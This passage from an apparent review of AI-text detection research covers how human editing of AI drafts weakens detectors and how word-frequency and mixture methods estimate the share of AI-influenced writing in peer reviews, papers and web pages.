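The first three rows show that editing worked, though modestly. The edited texts moved further towards their editors' own styles than towards other participants' styles, so people did not just make the drafts sound generically human. The last row shows that even after editing, the texts resembled AI writing much more than they resembled what the same people wrote alone.

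For the tasks in which participants considered style most important, editing lowered the average similarity to AI text from 0.73 to 0.69 and raised the similarity to the person's own writing from 0.51 to 0.56. This closed a little under half of the gap between the two similarities. For tasks in which participants cared slightly less about style, the remaining gap was larger, at about 0.18 compared with 0.13.

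The −1.43 probably overstates how much of the model's style was left. LUAR compared each edited text with only two samples of the person's writing, both from different tasks, and even a new text the person wrote alone would not have matched those samples perfectly. The texts were also somewhat artificial, since participants invented the details and nobody was going to receive the apology.

### What people change and what they leave

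Two of the study's examples show how differently a detector can respond to edits. One participant changed a letter of apology to British spelling, reworded a few phrases and added an aside about "causing a bit of a scene" in a restaurant. The word error rate, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced words as a share of the text, was 32%. Pangram's score fell by 0.999, from almost certainly AI to almost certainly human, although about two-thirds of the draft's words remained. Another participant edited wedding vows more lightly, with a word error rate of 9%, and the score did not change.

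If a text counts as AI when a model wrote at least half its words, the letter would still be AI text, and Pangram would have missed it. The examples also suggest that the average fall of 0.45 standard deviations probably combines some texts whose verdict changed with many whose scores hardly moved, because Pangram's scores tend to lie close to 0 or 1, as Thai and colleagues found for lightly polished texts.

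Participants changed some well-known signs of AI writing and overlooked others:

- **Contractions** were five times as common in the edited texts as in the drafts.
- **Em dashes** appeared 254 times in the drafts. Participants removed 23% of them.
- **Common AI words** mostly survived. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared between about 20 and 50 times in the AI text and at most once in the unaided writing, but participants deleted each of them only twice.
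- **Rarer AI words**, such as "dive" and "endeavor", disappeared completely, though there were fewer than ten of each to begin with.

("Delve", the most famous marker word of all, did not occur in any of the texts.)

Other edits were personal. Someone changed "cozy" to "comfortable", someone else added religious language to a eulogy, and several people simplified ornate sentences while others added clichés of their own. Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the texts. One person, who never put a space after a comma when writing alone, added two lines with a typo and no spaces after the commas. These lines raised the text's similarity to that person's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the typo and spacing, the similarity was only 0.70.

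Participants rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (a difference of *g* = 0.01). Their ratings agreed only weakly with LUAR's measurements (a correlation of 0.24). Perhaps they did not notice what remained of the model's style, or perhaps LUAR measures features that people do not think of as part of their style. In either case, an author's sincere belief that a text sounds like them is weak evidence of who drafted it. When asked how they would prefer to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose to edit an AI draft, 20 chose to write alone and three chose to use the draft unchanged.

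### Finding the AI passages after editing

A detector might still identify the passages an editor left alone, even if it misjudges the whole text. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) tested this in English and Russian by training two detectors to mark the AI passages in three kinds of mixed text. It found that AI writing that people had edited was the hardest kind.

Their measure, mean average precision, reaches 1 when a detector finds every AI passage and raises no false alarms. A marked passage counts as correct if its overlap with the true passage is at least half of all the text the two cover together. The better detector scored 0.84 when a model had filled gaps in a human text, 0.86 when a model had continued one, and 0.73 when a person had edited an AI text. The smaller detector scored 0.83, 0.79 and 0.66 in the same three cases.

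Tolstykh and colleagues gave their editors a different aim from the other two studies, asking them to break up the regular patterns of the AI text and to vary how much they changed and where. Their edits may therefore make detection harder than ordinary revision does. But the detectors had an advantage because they were trained on texts of the same kind. The results also depend on how the text was labeled. An automatic comparison with the original draft labeled unchanged wording as AI and everything the editors wrote as human, even when a sentence only put the model's idea in new words.

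Fragmentation probably explains part of the difficulty. Across all the mixed texts, the better detector was less accurate when a text contained six or more separate AI passages, and its most typical new error was to merge neighbouring passages into one. Text length mattered more. The share of AI passages it found fell from 84% in texts of up to 200 words to 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more, though about 95% of the passages it marked were still correct. The researchers had trained it on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, which may be why it missed so many passages in longer texts.

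Human edits can also make the AI wording around them harder to detect. Bao and colleagues found that after people edited AI text, scores from MixDetect, their detector for individual words, fell by 0.31 on average in the passages people had changed and by 0.11 in the passages they had left alone. MixDetect scores each word partly by its context, so nearby human writing makes AI wording look more human.

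### Why there is no curve of detection against editing

To measure how much of an AI draft a person has to change before a detector misses it, a study needs AI drafts at several known levels of human editing, a fixed set of human texts for comparison, and the same false positive rate throughout. None of these studies has all three.

Artemova and colleagues divided their texts by the amount of editing, but for a different comparison, in which detectors had to tell edited AI texts from unedited ones. Most detectors had a similar AUC whether the editors had changed 20% to 40% of a text or 60% to 80%, though AUC rose slightly overall as the share increased. Baumler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between the number of characters changed and the gain in similarity to the person's own writing. Many small edits increased the similarity about as much as a few long ones. Combining such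 results into a single curve would require treating three different quantities as one.

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) reports a test of how detection changes with the amount of AI editing in human drafts. A model edited each of 936 human drafts to three different degrees, and the detector had to tell the drafts from the same set of 936 fully AI-generated texts each time. The false positive rate is the share of the drafts, edited or not, that the detector labelled AI-generated.

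| Share of the human draft that a model edited | AUC | Sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 79% |
| 20–40% | 0.88 | 69% |
| 40–60% | 0.82 | 58% |
| 60–80% | 0.78 | 52% |

The decline is steady, but Beemo gives a good reason not to reverse the table to predict how human editing affects the detection of AI drafts. People and models who edited similar amounts of the same texts had quite different effects on Binoculars. The last row of the table shows that even after a model had edited most of a human draft, the detector could still usually distinguish it from a text that a model had written from scratch. The original writer's influence can evidently survive heavy editing, and the results of Baumler and colleagues suggest that this is also true when the original writer is a model.

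Human editing can make a text look more like AI writing to some detectors. *Style as a Confound* examined human-written academic papers that professional editors had revised. With heavier editing, some detectors' scores moved towards human writing and others', including Log-Rank's, moved towards AI writing, although the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation. In contrast, expert editing made Beemo's AI drafts look more human to Log-Rank, lowering its AUC from 0.87 to 0.77 with Qwen2-7B as the scoring model. One explanation is that editors push any text towards conventional polished prose, which is more predictable than much unedited human writing but less predictable than AI writing. If so, professional editing would make an AI draft resemble edited human writing in particular, and a test against unedited human texts would miss part of the effect.

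### Below the threshold but still measurable

Expert editing defeated several detectors in Beemo, and a few changes to a letter reversed Pangram's classification of it, yet EditLens and LUAR still found clear signs of AI in most edited texts. These findings are compatible because the threshold must be high enough for a detector to flag almost no human writing, so editing can bring a text below it long before the text's score is typical of human writing.

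On the normal approximation used above, the average Binoculars score of unedited AI texts in Beemo was about 1.4 standard deviations from the human average, in the direction of AI writing. Expert editing reduced the distance to about 0.4. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts lies 2.3 standard deviations from the human average in the same direction, so it misses nearly all the edited texts, even though their average score still differs from that of human texts.

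The same scale allows a rough comparison between experts and ordinary writers. Beemo's experts moved the average text by about 1.0 standard deviation on Binoculars and 0.6 on log probability with Qwen2-7B, while Baumler and colleagues' participants moved it by 0.45 on Pangram. Experts may remove more of the model's style, which would make sense given how much they rewrote, but the comparison can't establish this because the detectors and drafts differ. Pangram's scores are also far from normally distributed, and Beemo's older models made factual and formatting errors that gave editors more to correct.

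It is also hard to say how much newer detectors have improved on edited AI drafts, because the best current ones earned their high scores on fully AI-generated documents. EditLens's results suggest that a detector built to measure degrees of AI influence still gives useful information after people edit a text. However, the letter of apology shows that a commercial detector can give no useful information about an individual edited text.

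Even a small difference that remains after editing can be detectable in the average of a large collection. Suppose 20% of 10,000 texts are edited AI drafts that score, on average, 0.4 standard deviations above human writing. This raises the collection's average by 0.08 standard deviations. The standard error of that average is only 0.01, so the rise is easy to detect if the human average is known, even though Binoculars could identify hardly any of the 2,000 drafts individually.

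This is more plausible for real writing because Baumler and colleagues also found that different people's edited texts were much more alike than the texts they wrote alone (*g* = 1.42), though less alike than the original drafts (*g* = −0.69). People tended to make different changes but leave the same features of the model's style in place. Across many texts, the personal changes should largely average out and the shared features should add up.

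Like the share of flagged texts, the rise doesn't show how many texts began as AI drafts. Unedited drafts score an average of 1.4 standard deviations above human writing on Binoculars, so an analyst who calibrated the detector on those drafts would estimate the AI share at about 6% instead of 20%.

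## Estimating the AI share of a collection from word frequencies

An analyst can estimate the AI share of a collection by comparing how often certain words occur with how often they would occur if people had written everything unaided. Mixture models use samples of both human and AI writing. Excess-word methods need only human writing from before ChatGPT, and treat a sudden rise in marker words as a sign of AI use. A recent study of this kind found such signs in 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025, although AI may have influenced only a small part of many of them.

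### A mixture of two sources

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed a mixture model to study peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a human reviewer would produce the sentence *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a language model would. If a share α of the sentences came from the model, the probability of *x* in the collection is

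$$(1-\alpha)P(x)+\alpha Q(x).$$

(Here α is the prevalence, which earlier formulas called *p*.) For *n* independent sentences, the logarithm of the probability of the whole collection is

$$L(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\big).$$

The estimate is the α that makes *L* largest, which is the mixture most likely to have produced the observed sentences.

With a single word, the estimate reduces to the earlier formula for prevalence. If the word occurs in a share *h* of human sentences, a share *m* of AI sentences and a share *f* of the sentences in the collection, then

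$$\alpha=\frac{f-h}{m-h}.$$

The likelihood extends this formula to hundreds of words at once and gives more weight to those that separate the two sources well.

Nobody can estimate the probability of every possible sentence, so Liang and colleagues record only which adjectives a sentence contains and treat them as independent:

$$P(x)=\prod_{t\in x}p_t\prod_{t\notin x}(1-p_t).$$

Here *p*ₜ is the share of human sentences that contain the adjective *t*, and *Q* uses the corresponding shares for AI sentences. Some adjectives are very informative. In reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, a sentence was about ten times as likely as before to contain "commendable" and 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous".

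### Where the two samples come from

Liang and colleagues estimated *P* from ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022. They estimated *Q* from reviews that a model wrote after being given the papers and the conference's instructions to reviewers. They then mixed set-aside human and AI reviews, with AI shares from 0% to 25%, and checked whether the method recovered the share. The error was below 1.8 percentage points for two conferences and below 2.4 for a third. Counting the sentences flagged by a classifier trained on the same reviews gave errors of up to 11.2 points. Liang's later dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), reports that three published detectors gave nearly the same estimate whatever the true share was.

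These tests show that the method works when *Q* resembles the AI text in the collection, but real reviewers may use models quite differently. In two further experiments, the estimate barely rose when ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar in human reviews, but the method counted reviews as AI text when a model had expanded them from a reviewer's brief outline. So α can be high even if reviewers form all the judgments themselves and leave the wording to a model.

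A model prompted with only the title of a scientific paper would produce invented results, so Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), had a model reduce each human paragraph to an outline and then write a new paragraph from it. This gave the human and AI samples nearly the same content. The researchers also used the full vocabulary instead of only adjectives, and their test errors stayed below 3.5 points.

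### Reviews, papers, complaints and press releases

The table shows the estimated share of AI-modified sentences in several collections. The middle column gives the estimates for text written before ChatGPT's release, where the true share should be about zero.

| Collection | Before ChatGPT | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, ICLR 2024 | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| Reviews, NeurIPS 2023 | 1.9% | 9.1% |
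| Reviews, CoRL 2023 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Reviews, EMNLP 2023 | no data | 16.9% |
| Computer-science abstracts, September 2024 | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Mathematics abstracts, September 2024 | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstracts in Nature-family journals, September 2024 | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Consumer complaints, August 2024 | 1.5% | 17.7% |
| Press releases on Newswire, September 2024 | 2.3% | 23.8% |
| United Nations press releases, third quarter of 2024 | 2.5% | 13.7% |

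Among reviews, the estimated share was highest at EMNLP, a conference on language processing whose reviewers probably knew these tools early. Reviews for Nature-family journals showed no clear increase. Liang and colleagues also found higher shares in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in reviews where the reviewer reported low confidence.

The last three rows come from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which also covers LinkedIn job posts. The AI share of those posts was 3% to 4% overall but much higher among small firms. Among firms that advertised at most two jobs a year, it was 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980.

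Some of these estimates are probably two or three percentage points too high, at least for the kind of AI text in the tests. In test mixtures of United Nations press releases, the method always overestimated the share, and an estimate of 13.7% corresponded to a true share of about 10.6%. Correcting the other estimates in the same way lowers the share for complaints from 17.7% to about 15.7%, and for Newswire text from 23.8% to about 21%. But the method also misses an unmeasured amount of AI text that people have heavily edited, which is why Liang and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

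The estimates for complaints and press releases rose quickly in 2023 and then almost levelled off. Adoption may have slowed, or newer models may have become harder to recognise. The evidence slightly favours slower adoption. When the researchers built *Q* from a model released in August 2024, the estimates for press releases were only a little higher and levelled off in the same way. Estimates for computer-science abstracts, made with much the same method, also kept rising through September 2024, so the method could evidently still detect growth.

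### Why two mixture models gave 18% and 35%

An earlier version of the study of scientific papers estimated the AI share of computer-science abstracts at about 18% in February 2024. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, estimated 35% for similar abstracts in January. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the examples of AI text that the two studies used.

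Geng and Trotta gave GPT-3.5 10,000 real abstracts from 2022 with simple prompts such as "Revise the following sentences". For each word *i*, they measured the relative change *rᵢ* in its frequency. If *hᵢ* is the word's normal frequency and a share α of abstracts has gone through such a revision, the observed frequency should be

$$f_i=h_i+\alpha\,h_i\,r_i.$$

They then chose the value of α that best fitted the frequencies of many words. These included words that AI revision makes rarer as well as words it makes more common. In computer-science abstracts, revision cut the frequency of "is" by 14% and doubled that of "significant".

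Revising an abstract changes fewer words than rewriting it from an outline, so the same change in the collection implies a larger share of AI-influenced abstracts if models were used for revision. If "is" has become 5% rarer in the collection and revision makes it 14% rarer in revised abstracts, the implied share of abstracts is 5/14, or 36%. If rewriting from an outline made it 28% rarer, the share would be 18%. One of the two studies also estimates a share of sentences, while the other estimates a share of abstracts.

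Geng and Trotta call their result "LLM impact" instead of a proportion, which seems right because the 35% means that vocabulary changed as much as if GPT-3.5 had revised 35% of the abstracts with that prompt. An estimate from a single word can differ from the overall one. In real abstracts from all fields, "is" became over 10% rarer during 2023, while revision by GPT-3.5 made it 9% to 16% rarer, depending on the field. This word alone would imply that a model had revised well over half of all abstracts. Either authors used prompts that reduced the word's frequency more, or something else also made it rarer.

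### Excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided the choice of AI examples altogether. They adapted the idea of excess mortality, in which researchers compare deaths during a pandemic with the number they would have expected without it. For 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they calculated the share that contained each word and projected the trend from 2021 and 2022 forward:

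$$h_{2024}=f_{2022}+2\max(f_{2022}-f_{2021},\,0).$$

If a word occurred in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.5% in 2022, its expected frequency in 2024 would be 5.5%. For a word in decline, the expected frequency stays at the 2022 level, which makes a false excess less likely.

"Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, whereas no word exceeded its projection by even one point in any year from 2013 to 2019. The pandemic also produced many excess words, but nearly all of them named subjects, such as "remdesivir". Nearly all the excess words in 2024 were style words, and two-thirds of these 379 style words were verbs.

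The excess *f* − *h* is a lower bound on the AI share α, because the mixture formula rearranges to *f* − *h* = α(*m* − *h*) and *m* − *h* cannot exceed 1. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a suitable set raises the bound. Kobak and colleagues tried a set of 291 rarer words and a separate set of ten common ones, such as "crucial", "insights" and "within". The excess was 13.6 points for the first set and 13.4 for the second, so they concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

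### From a lower bound to an estimate

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, observed that the same numbers support a higher bound. The unknown *m*, the share of AI-influenced texts that contain the word, can be at most 1. Putting 1 in its place gives

$$\alpha=\frac{f-h}{m-h}\;\ge\;\frac{f-h}{1-h}\;\ge\;f-h.$$

In December 2025, "these" occurred in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The 17-point gap implies that at least 17% of the abstracts were AI-influenced. But a third of the AI-influenced abstracts would probably have contained "these" anyway, and the gap doesn't count them. Dividing the gap by the share of abstracts expected not to contain "these" gives a tighter lower bound of 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

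The bound is close to the true share when nearly every AI-influenced text contains at least one word from the set. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore started with the rarest of the 379 style words, added more common ones, and discarded sets that made the statistical error too large. In abstracts, the 200 rarest words gave a bound of only 11%. The researchers used the highest bound from the remaining sets as their estimate of the AI share.

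They applied the method to 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 and based the expected word frequencies on the trend from 2018 to 2022. A marker word is more likely to appear in a longer section, so they also sampled random passages of 255 words. The table shows the results for December 2025.

| Part of the paper | Entire part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
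| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

For full papers, the estimate rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. The 2025 estimate was 85% for papers from South Korea, 82% for China, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. It averaged 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for all others.

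Authors who write in a second language have a reason to use these tools, but Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers might use them just as often and be better at removing unnatural words from the output. That could explain some of the difference. The sample may overstate AI use in biomedicine as a whole, because it contains only open-access papers with standard sections. In the 2024 abstracts, the gap was about 20 points for MDPI and Frontiers, two large open-access publishers, and 7 points for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*.

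### Why the estimates for papers differ

The next table compares estimates for scientific papers by year of publication. The figures for Siler's 2026 study, *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, are the ones Holzwarth and colleagues cite.

| Source | Collection | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | | at least 13.5% | |
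| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% |
| Gray | Full papers, all fields | about 1% | 12% | |
| Siler | Full papers, four publishers | 12% | 36% | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 19% | 52% | 77% |

The figure of about 1% comes from *ChatGPT "contamination"* (Gray, 2024), one of the first estimates for all of science. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) repeated the estimate with words that were still becoming more common. Gray assumed that without AI, the number of papers containing at least two of eight marker words would have kept growing at its fastest yearly rate from 2017 to 2022. In 2024, there were about 731,000 more such papers than expected at that rate, or 12.2% of all papers. As a check, Gray counted "red", "blue" and "yellow" in the same way and found almost no surplus.

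The same eight words gave a surplus of only 1.4% when Gray searched just titles and abstracts. An abstract is short and so unlikely to contain two of the eight words, which makes *m* small, and the gap α(*m* − *h*) is then small even if α is large. This is also the main reason the 12% for full papers is so far below 52%, although the two collections cover different fields.

Siler's method compares how often marker words occur per thousand words in papers from before and after 2022, and measures how much the two distributions differ. If the newer papers are a mixture of human and AI-influenced writing, this difference equals α × TV, where α is the AI-influenced share and TV is the total variation distance between the human and AI-influenced distributions. It equals α only if every AI-influenced paper uses marker words more often than every human paper, which is not true. A TV of 0.74 would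 be enough to reconcile Siler's estimate of 57% with the 77% estimated for biomedical papers.

Surveys of researchers don't settle which estimate is best. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance. That is close to their 77%, but the share of researchers who use AI can differ from the share of papers written with it, since most papers have several authors. Surveys could support nearly any estimate for 2024. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. In a smaller survey, 50% had used it to fix grammar or rephrase text. Gray considers 12% consistent with the evidence because 9% of researchers in one survey used AI "frequently" or "very frequently" for direct writing tasks. Holzwarth and colleagues apparently cite the same survey, but for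 the 43% who used AI for such tasks at all.

Disclosures are a more direct check, but they are rare. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer-science papers from February 2024 and found two that disclosed AI use in the writing. *Lexical Diffusion* compared papers in one ophthalmology journal that disclosed AI writing assistance with papers that did not. The disclosing papers used more marker words in their discussion sections, but there was no clear difference in the use of ordinary academic words. This supports the link between marker words and AI use. The real difference may be larger, since some authors who disclosed nothing probably used AI too.

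### When people change their own vocabulary

All these methods assume that people who don't use AI have kept writing much as they did before. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), using unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in a model's words. For each marker word, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this comparison 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, and their use typically peaked about 50% above the comparison.

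In an experiment by the same researchers, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Three minutes after the game, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. This shows that people pick up a chatbot's words quickly, but not how long they keep them.

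If people themselves use marker words more, the expected frequency *h* is too low and the estimated AI share is too high. This effect is too small to explain much of the rise in rare words such as "delves", which became 28 times as common in abstracts. It is harder to rule out for common words such as "these", which was about 50% more common than expected in December 2025, a relative rise no larger than the one in speech. But people's own usage probably explains only a small part of the rise in "these", because the spoken effect was much weaker for words that ChatGPT favours less strongly.

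People also avoid marker words. Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" became rarer in abstracts after researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT in March and April 2024, while "significant" and "additionally" continued to rise. In podcasts, "delve" eventually fell below the comparison level. Avoidance may not explain the whole decline, because Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models.

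*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites such changes as a reason that detection from single words is becoming less stable. An analyst who kept counting "delve" would conclude that AI use had fallen. Using a large set of words reduces this risk, but a set chosen because its words became more common after 2022 may include some that people adopted on their own.

### Small errors near the ceiling

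The tighter bound can also be written as

$$\alpha=1-\frac{1-f}{1-h}.$$

This compares the share of texts with no marker word to the share one would expect. When *h* is close to 1, very few texts should lack a marker word, and the estimate depends on that small remainder. If *h* is wrong by a small amount ε, the estimate changes by about

$$-\frac{1-\alpha}{1-h}\,\varepsilon.$$

The British estimate is sensitive to small changes in the expected share. About 95% of British papers from 2025 contained a marker word, and the estimate of 28% implies an expected share of about 93%. If the expected share were 94%, the estimate would fall to 17%, and if it were 92%, it would rise to 38%. Holzwarth and colleagues report a standard error of seven percentage points for this estimate.

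A high estimate is less sensitive to errors in the projection. Suppose the researchers expected 95% of papers to contain a marker word if no one used AI, and so estimated an AI share of 89% for December 2025. If the correct expectation were 97%, the share would be 82%. The expectation would have to be 99% to bring the share down to 45%, which would make human papers without a marker word five times rarer than the trend predicts. A change that large seems unlikely, but the projection extends three years beyond the last data from before ChatGPT.

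The method's validation doesn't test this projection. Holzwarth and colleagues simulated 100,000 texts a year with 500 marker words and recovered the true AI share to within two points. In the simulation, the human frequencies are known and never change. Each word appears independently of the others, so almost every AI text contains a marker. For example, with 40 words that each occur in 4% of human texts and 15% of AI texts, about 20% of human texts but only 0.15% of AI texts would contain none of them.

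In real texts, marker words tend to appear together. infoDOCKET's *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" in full papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. Some correlation would appear even if the words were chosen independently, because the 2024 papers mix human and AI-influenced writing. But if models leave many markers in some papers and none in others, *m* is below 1 and the method underestimates AI use. In the example with 40 words, if 20% of AI-influenced texts had no marker, the estimate would be about a quarter too low. Clustering and changes in people's own vocabulary therefore bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the size of each effect is unknown.

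### What "signs of AI" leaves open

The 89% counts papers in which a model influenced any of the wording, so a paper whose authors asked a model to smooth the opening paragraph counts as much as one that a model wrote entirely. Gray thinks most uses may be innocuous polishing or translation, and points out that word counts cannot distinguish these uses from the generation of whole papers.

The shorter passages give a better idea of the extent of AI influence. In December 2025, only 40% of random 255-word passages from full papers showed signs of AI, although this may be an underestimate because a short passage can easily contain no marker word. A 5,000-word paper has about 20 such passages. If AI influence were scattered among them at random, practically every paper would contain some. But 11% of papers showed none, which suggests that some authors use AI throughout and others hardly at all.

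Sentence-level estimates, like an average EditLens score, don't show how AI-influenced text is distributed across documents. The estimate of 22.5% of sentences in computer-science abstracts could reflect complete rewrites of some abstracts or a sentence or two in each.

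## What detectors find when run over public text

Detectors run over large samples of public text flag anything from under 1% of pages on US government websites to about half of new online articles. The figures differ partly because some studies count all pages and others only new ones, and because they treat partly AI-written text differently. Most of the figures come from one company's detectors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent detectors would be. For scientific papers, estimates from word frequencies can be far higher, largely because they count a paper if a model changed any part of it.

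### One web page in ten

Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. Common Crawl is a nonprofit archive that makes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Pew scored the text of each page with Open Pangram, a public version of EditLens, which estimates the extent of AI editing on a scale from 0 to 1. Pew counted a page as showing signs of AI if it scored at least 0.2, as 10% of the sampled pages did in the July 2026 snapshot.

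The share differs greatly between types of site, as Pew Research Center's figures show.

| Site type | Second half of 2022 | Second half of 2024 | 2026 | Pages sampled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 669 |

The figures for .gov sites are too uncertain to show a trend. The 0.8% for 2026 amounts to about five pages, and the detector also flagged about five of the roughly 1,500 .gov pages from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. The rise on .com and .org sites is far too large to be due to chance.

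Pew also counted some well-known signs of AI writing across all its pages, as a check independent of the detector. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as common, and words such as "delve" and "testament" rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words. But most of the rise in these words happened during 2023, when they went from 12 in the first half of the year to 21 in the second, while the flagged share of .com pages rose only from 1.6% to 2.8%. The extra AI pages can't have caused that jump, since these words would have to make up about 8% of their text. A change in the kinds of pages the crawler collected seems a likelier cause, which would make the word counts a poor check on the trend.

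### What 96% agreement means

To see whether the result depended on the detector, Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram 3.3, the company's commercial detector. The two detectors gave the same verdict on 96% of pages, but their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.61. It is defined as

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement one would expect if each detector flagged the same number of pages as it did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

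When AI pages are rare, two detectors will agree on most pages by chance. If each flagged a random 5% of pages, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5% of them, nearly always because both labeled the page "human". Pew's two figures imply a chance agreement of about 90%, so the detectors could have beaten chance by at most about ten percentage points. They beat it by about six.

From the same figures, each detector must have flagged about 5% of the pages on average. Both flagged about 3.4% of them, and just one or the other flagged another 4%. So when at least one detector flagged a page, both did a little under half the time. The two detectors come from the same company, yet they disagree too often about flagged pages to be a good basis for judging a single page.

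*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, described earlier, compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles and found the opposite pattern, with lower agreement (88.2%) but a higher kappa (0.764). The researchers had chosen 500 articles that Pangram labelled human and 500 that it labelled AI, so chance agreement was only 50%. If the detectors behaved the same way on a collection in which Pangram flagged 5% of articles, agreement would rise to 97% and kappa would fall to about 0.71, so both measures are hard to interpret without knowing how common flagged texts are.

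Pew also reports that the two detectors gave similar totals for each snapshot. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers chose the 0.2 threshold to bring Open Pangram's results close to those of Pangram 3.3. But Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Pangram 3.3 flagged very few, so most of that 1% is probably error.

### From pages flagged to pages influenced

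Pew's 10% is a share of pages flagged, not a prevalence. The correction for a detector's errors, given earlier as *p* = (*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*), requires a false positive rate *a* and a sensitivity *s*. The old pages suggest a false positive rate of about 1%. If the sensitivity is 90%, the prevalence is

$$\frac{0.10-0.01}{0.90-0.01}\approx 10\%.$$

The estimate barely changes because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. In 10,000 pages, the detector would miss about 100 AI-influenced ones and wrongly flag about 90 human-written ones.

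If people edit so many of their AI drafts that sensitivity falls to 60%, the errors no longer balance, and the prevalence is

$$\frac{0.10-0.01}{0.60-0.01}\approx 15\%.$$

Nobody has measured how sensitive detectors are to the AI-influenced pages that people actually publish. Visokay and colleagues found that their open version of Pangram caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts. Using that rate as the sensitivity would give a prevalence of about 13%, but their own estimate for August 2026 is 24%. One likely reason for the gap is that their estimate also covers pages in other languages, where the detector missed most AI text, so the correction is larger.

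The false positive rate may also have changed. If people now write a little more like language models, and the detector flags 2% of current human-written pages instead of 1%, the estimated prevalence is 9%, assuming a sensitivity of 90%. This error matters much less than the uncertainty about edited drafts.

### New pages and new articles

Many pages in a 2026 snapshot are older than ChatGPT. To exclude them, Pew's researchers used the publication date in a page's code, but only 10% to 15% of pages have one. Of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI. The same correction raises this to 38% if sensitivity is 90% and to 58% if it is 60%. Pew cautions that the dated pages are not a random sample of the web.

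Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled web pages using the Internet Archive, which records when it first saved each web address. For each of the 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 addresses first saved that month, with no more than one from any host so that a few large sites could not dominate. They then retrieved the oldest saved copy of each page, extracted its visible text and kept the longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words.

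Before choosing a detector, they tested four on text length, on the presence of web page code, on different model families and versions, and on five languages:

- **Binoculars** was unreliable on short texts. With 11 to 50 words, it caught 96.6% of AI texts but also flagged 17.9% of human ones. Embedding AI texts in web page code lowered the share it caught from 100% to 88.6%.
- **DivEye** gave completely different scores to the same text with and without such code, and could not separate human from AI text in most languages other than English.
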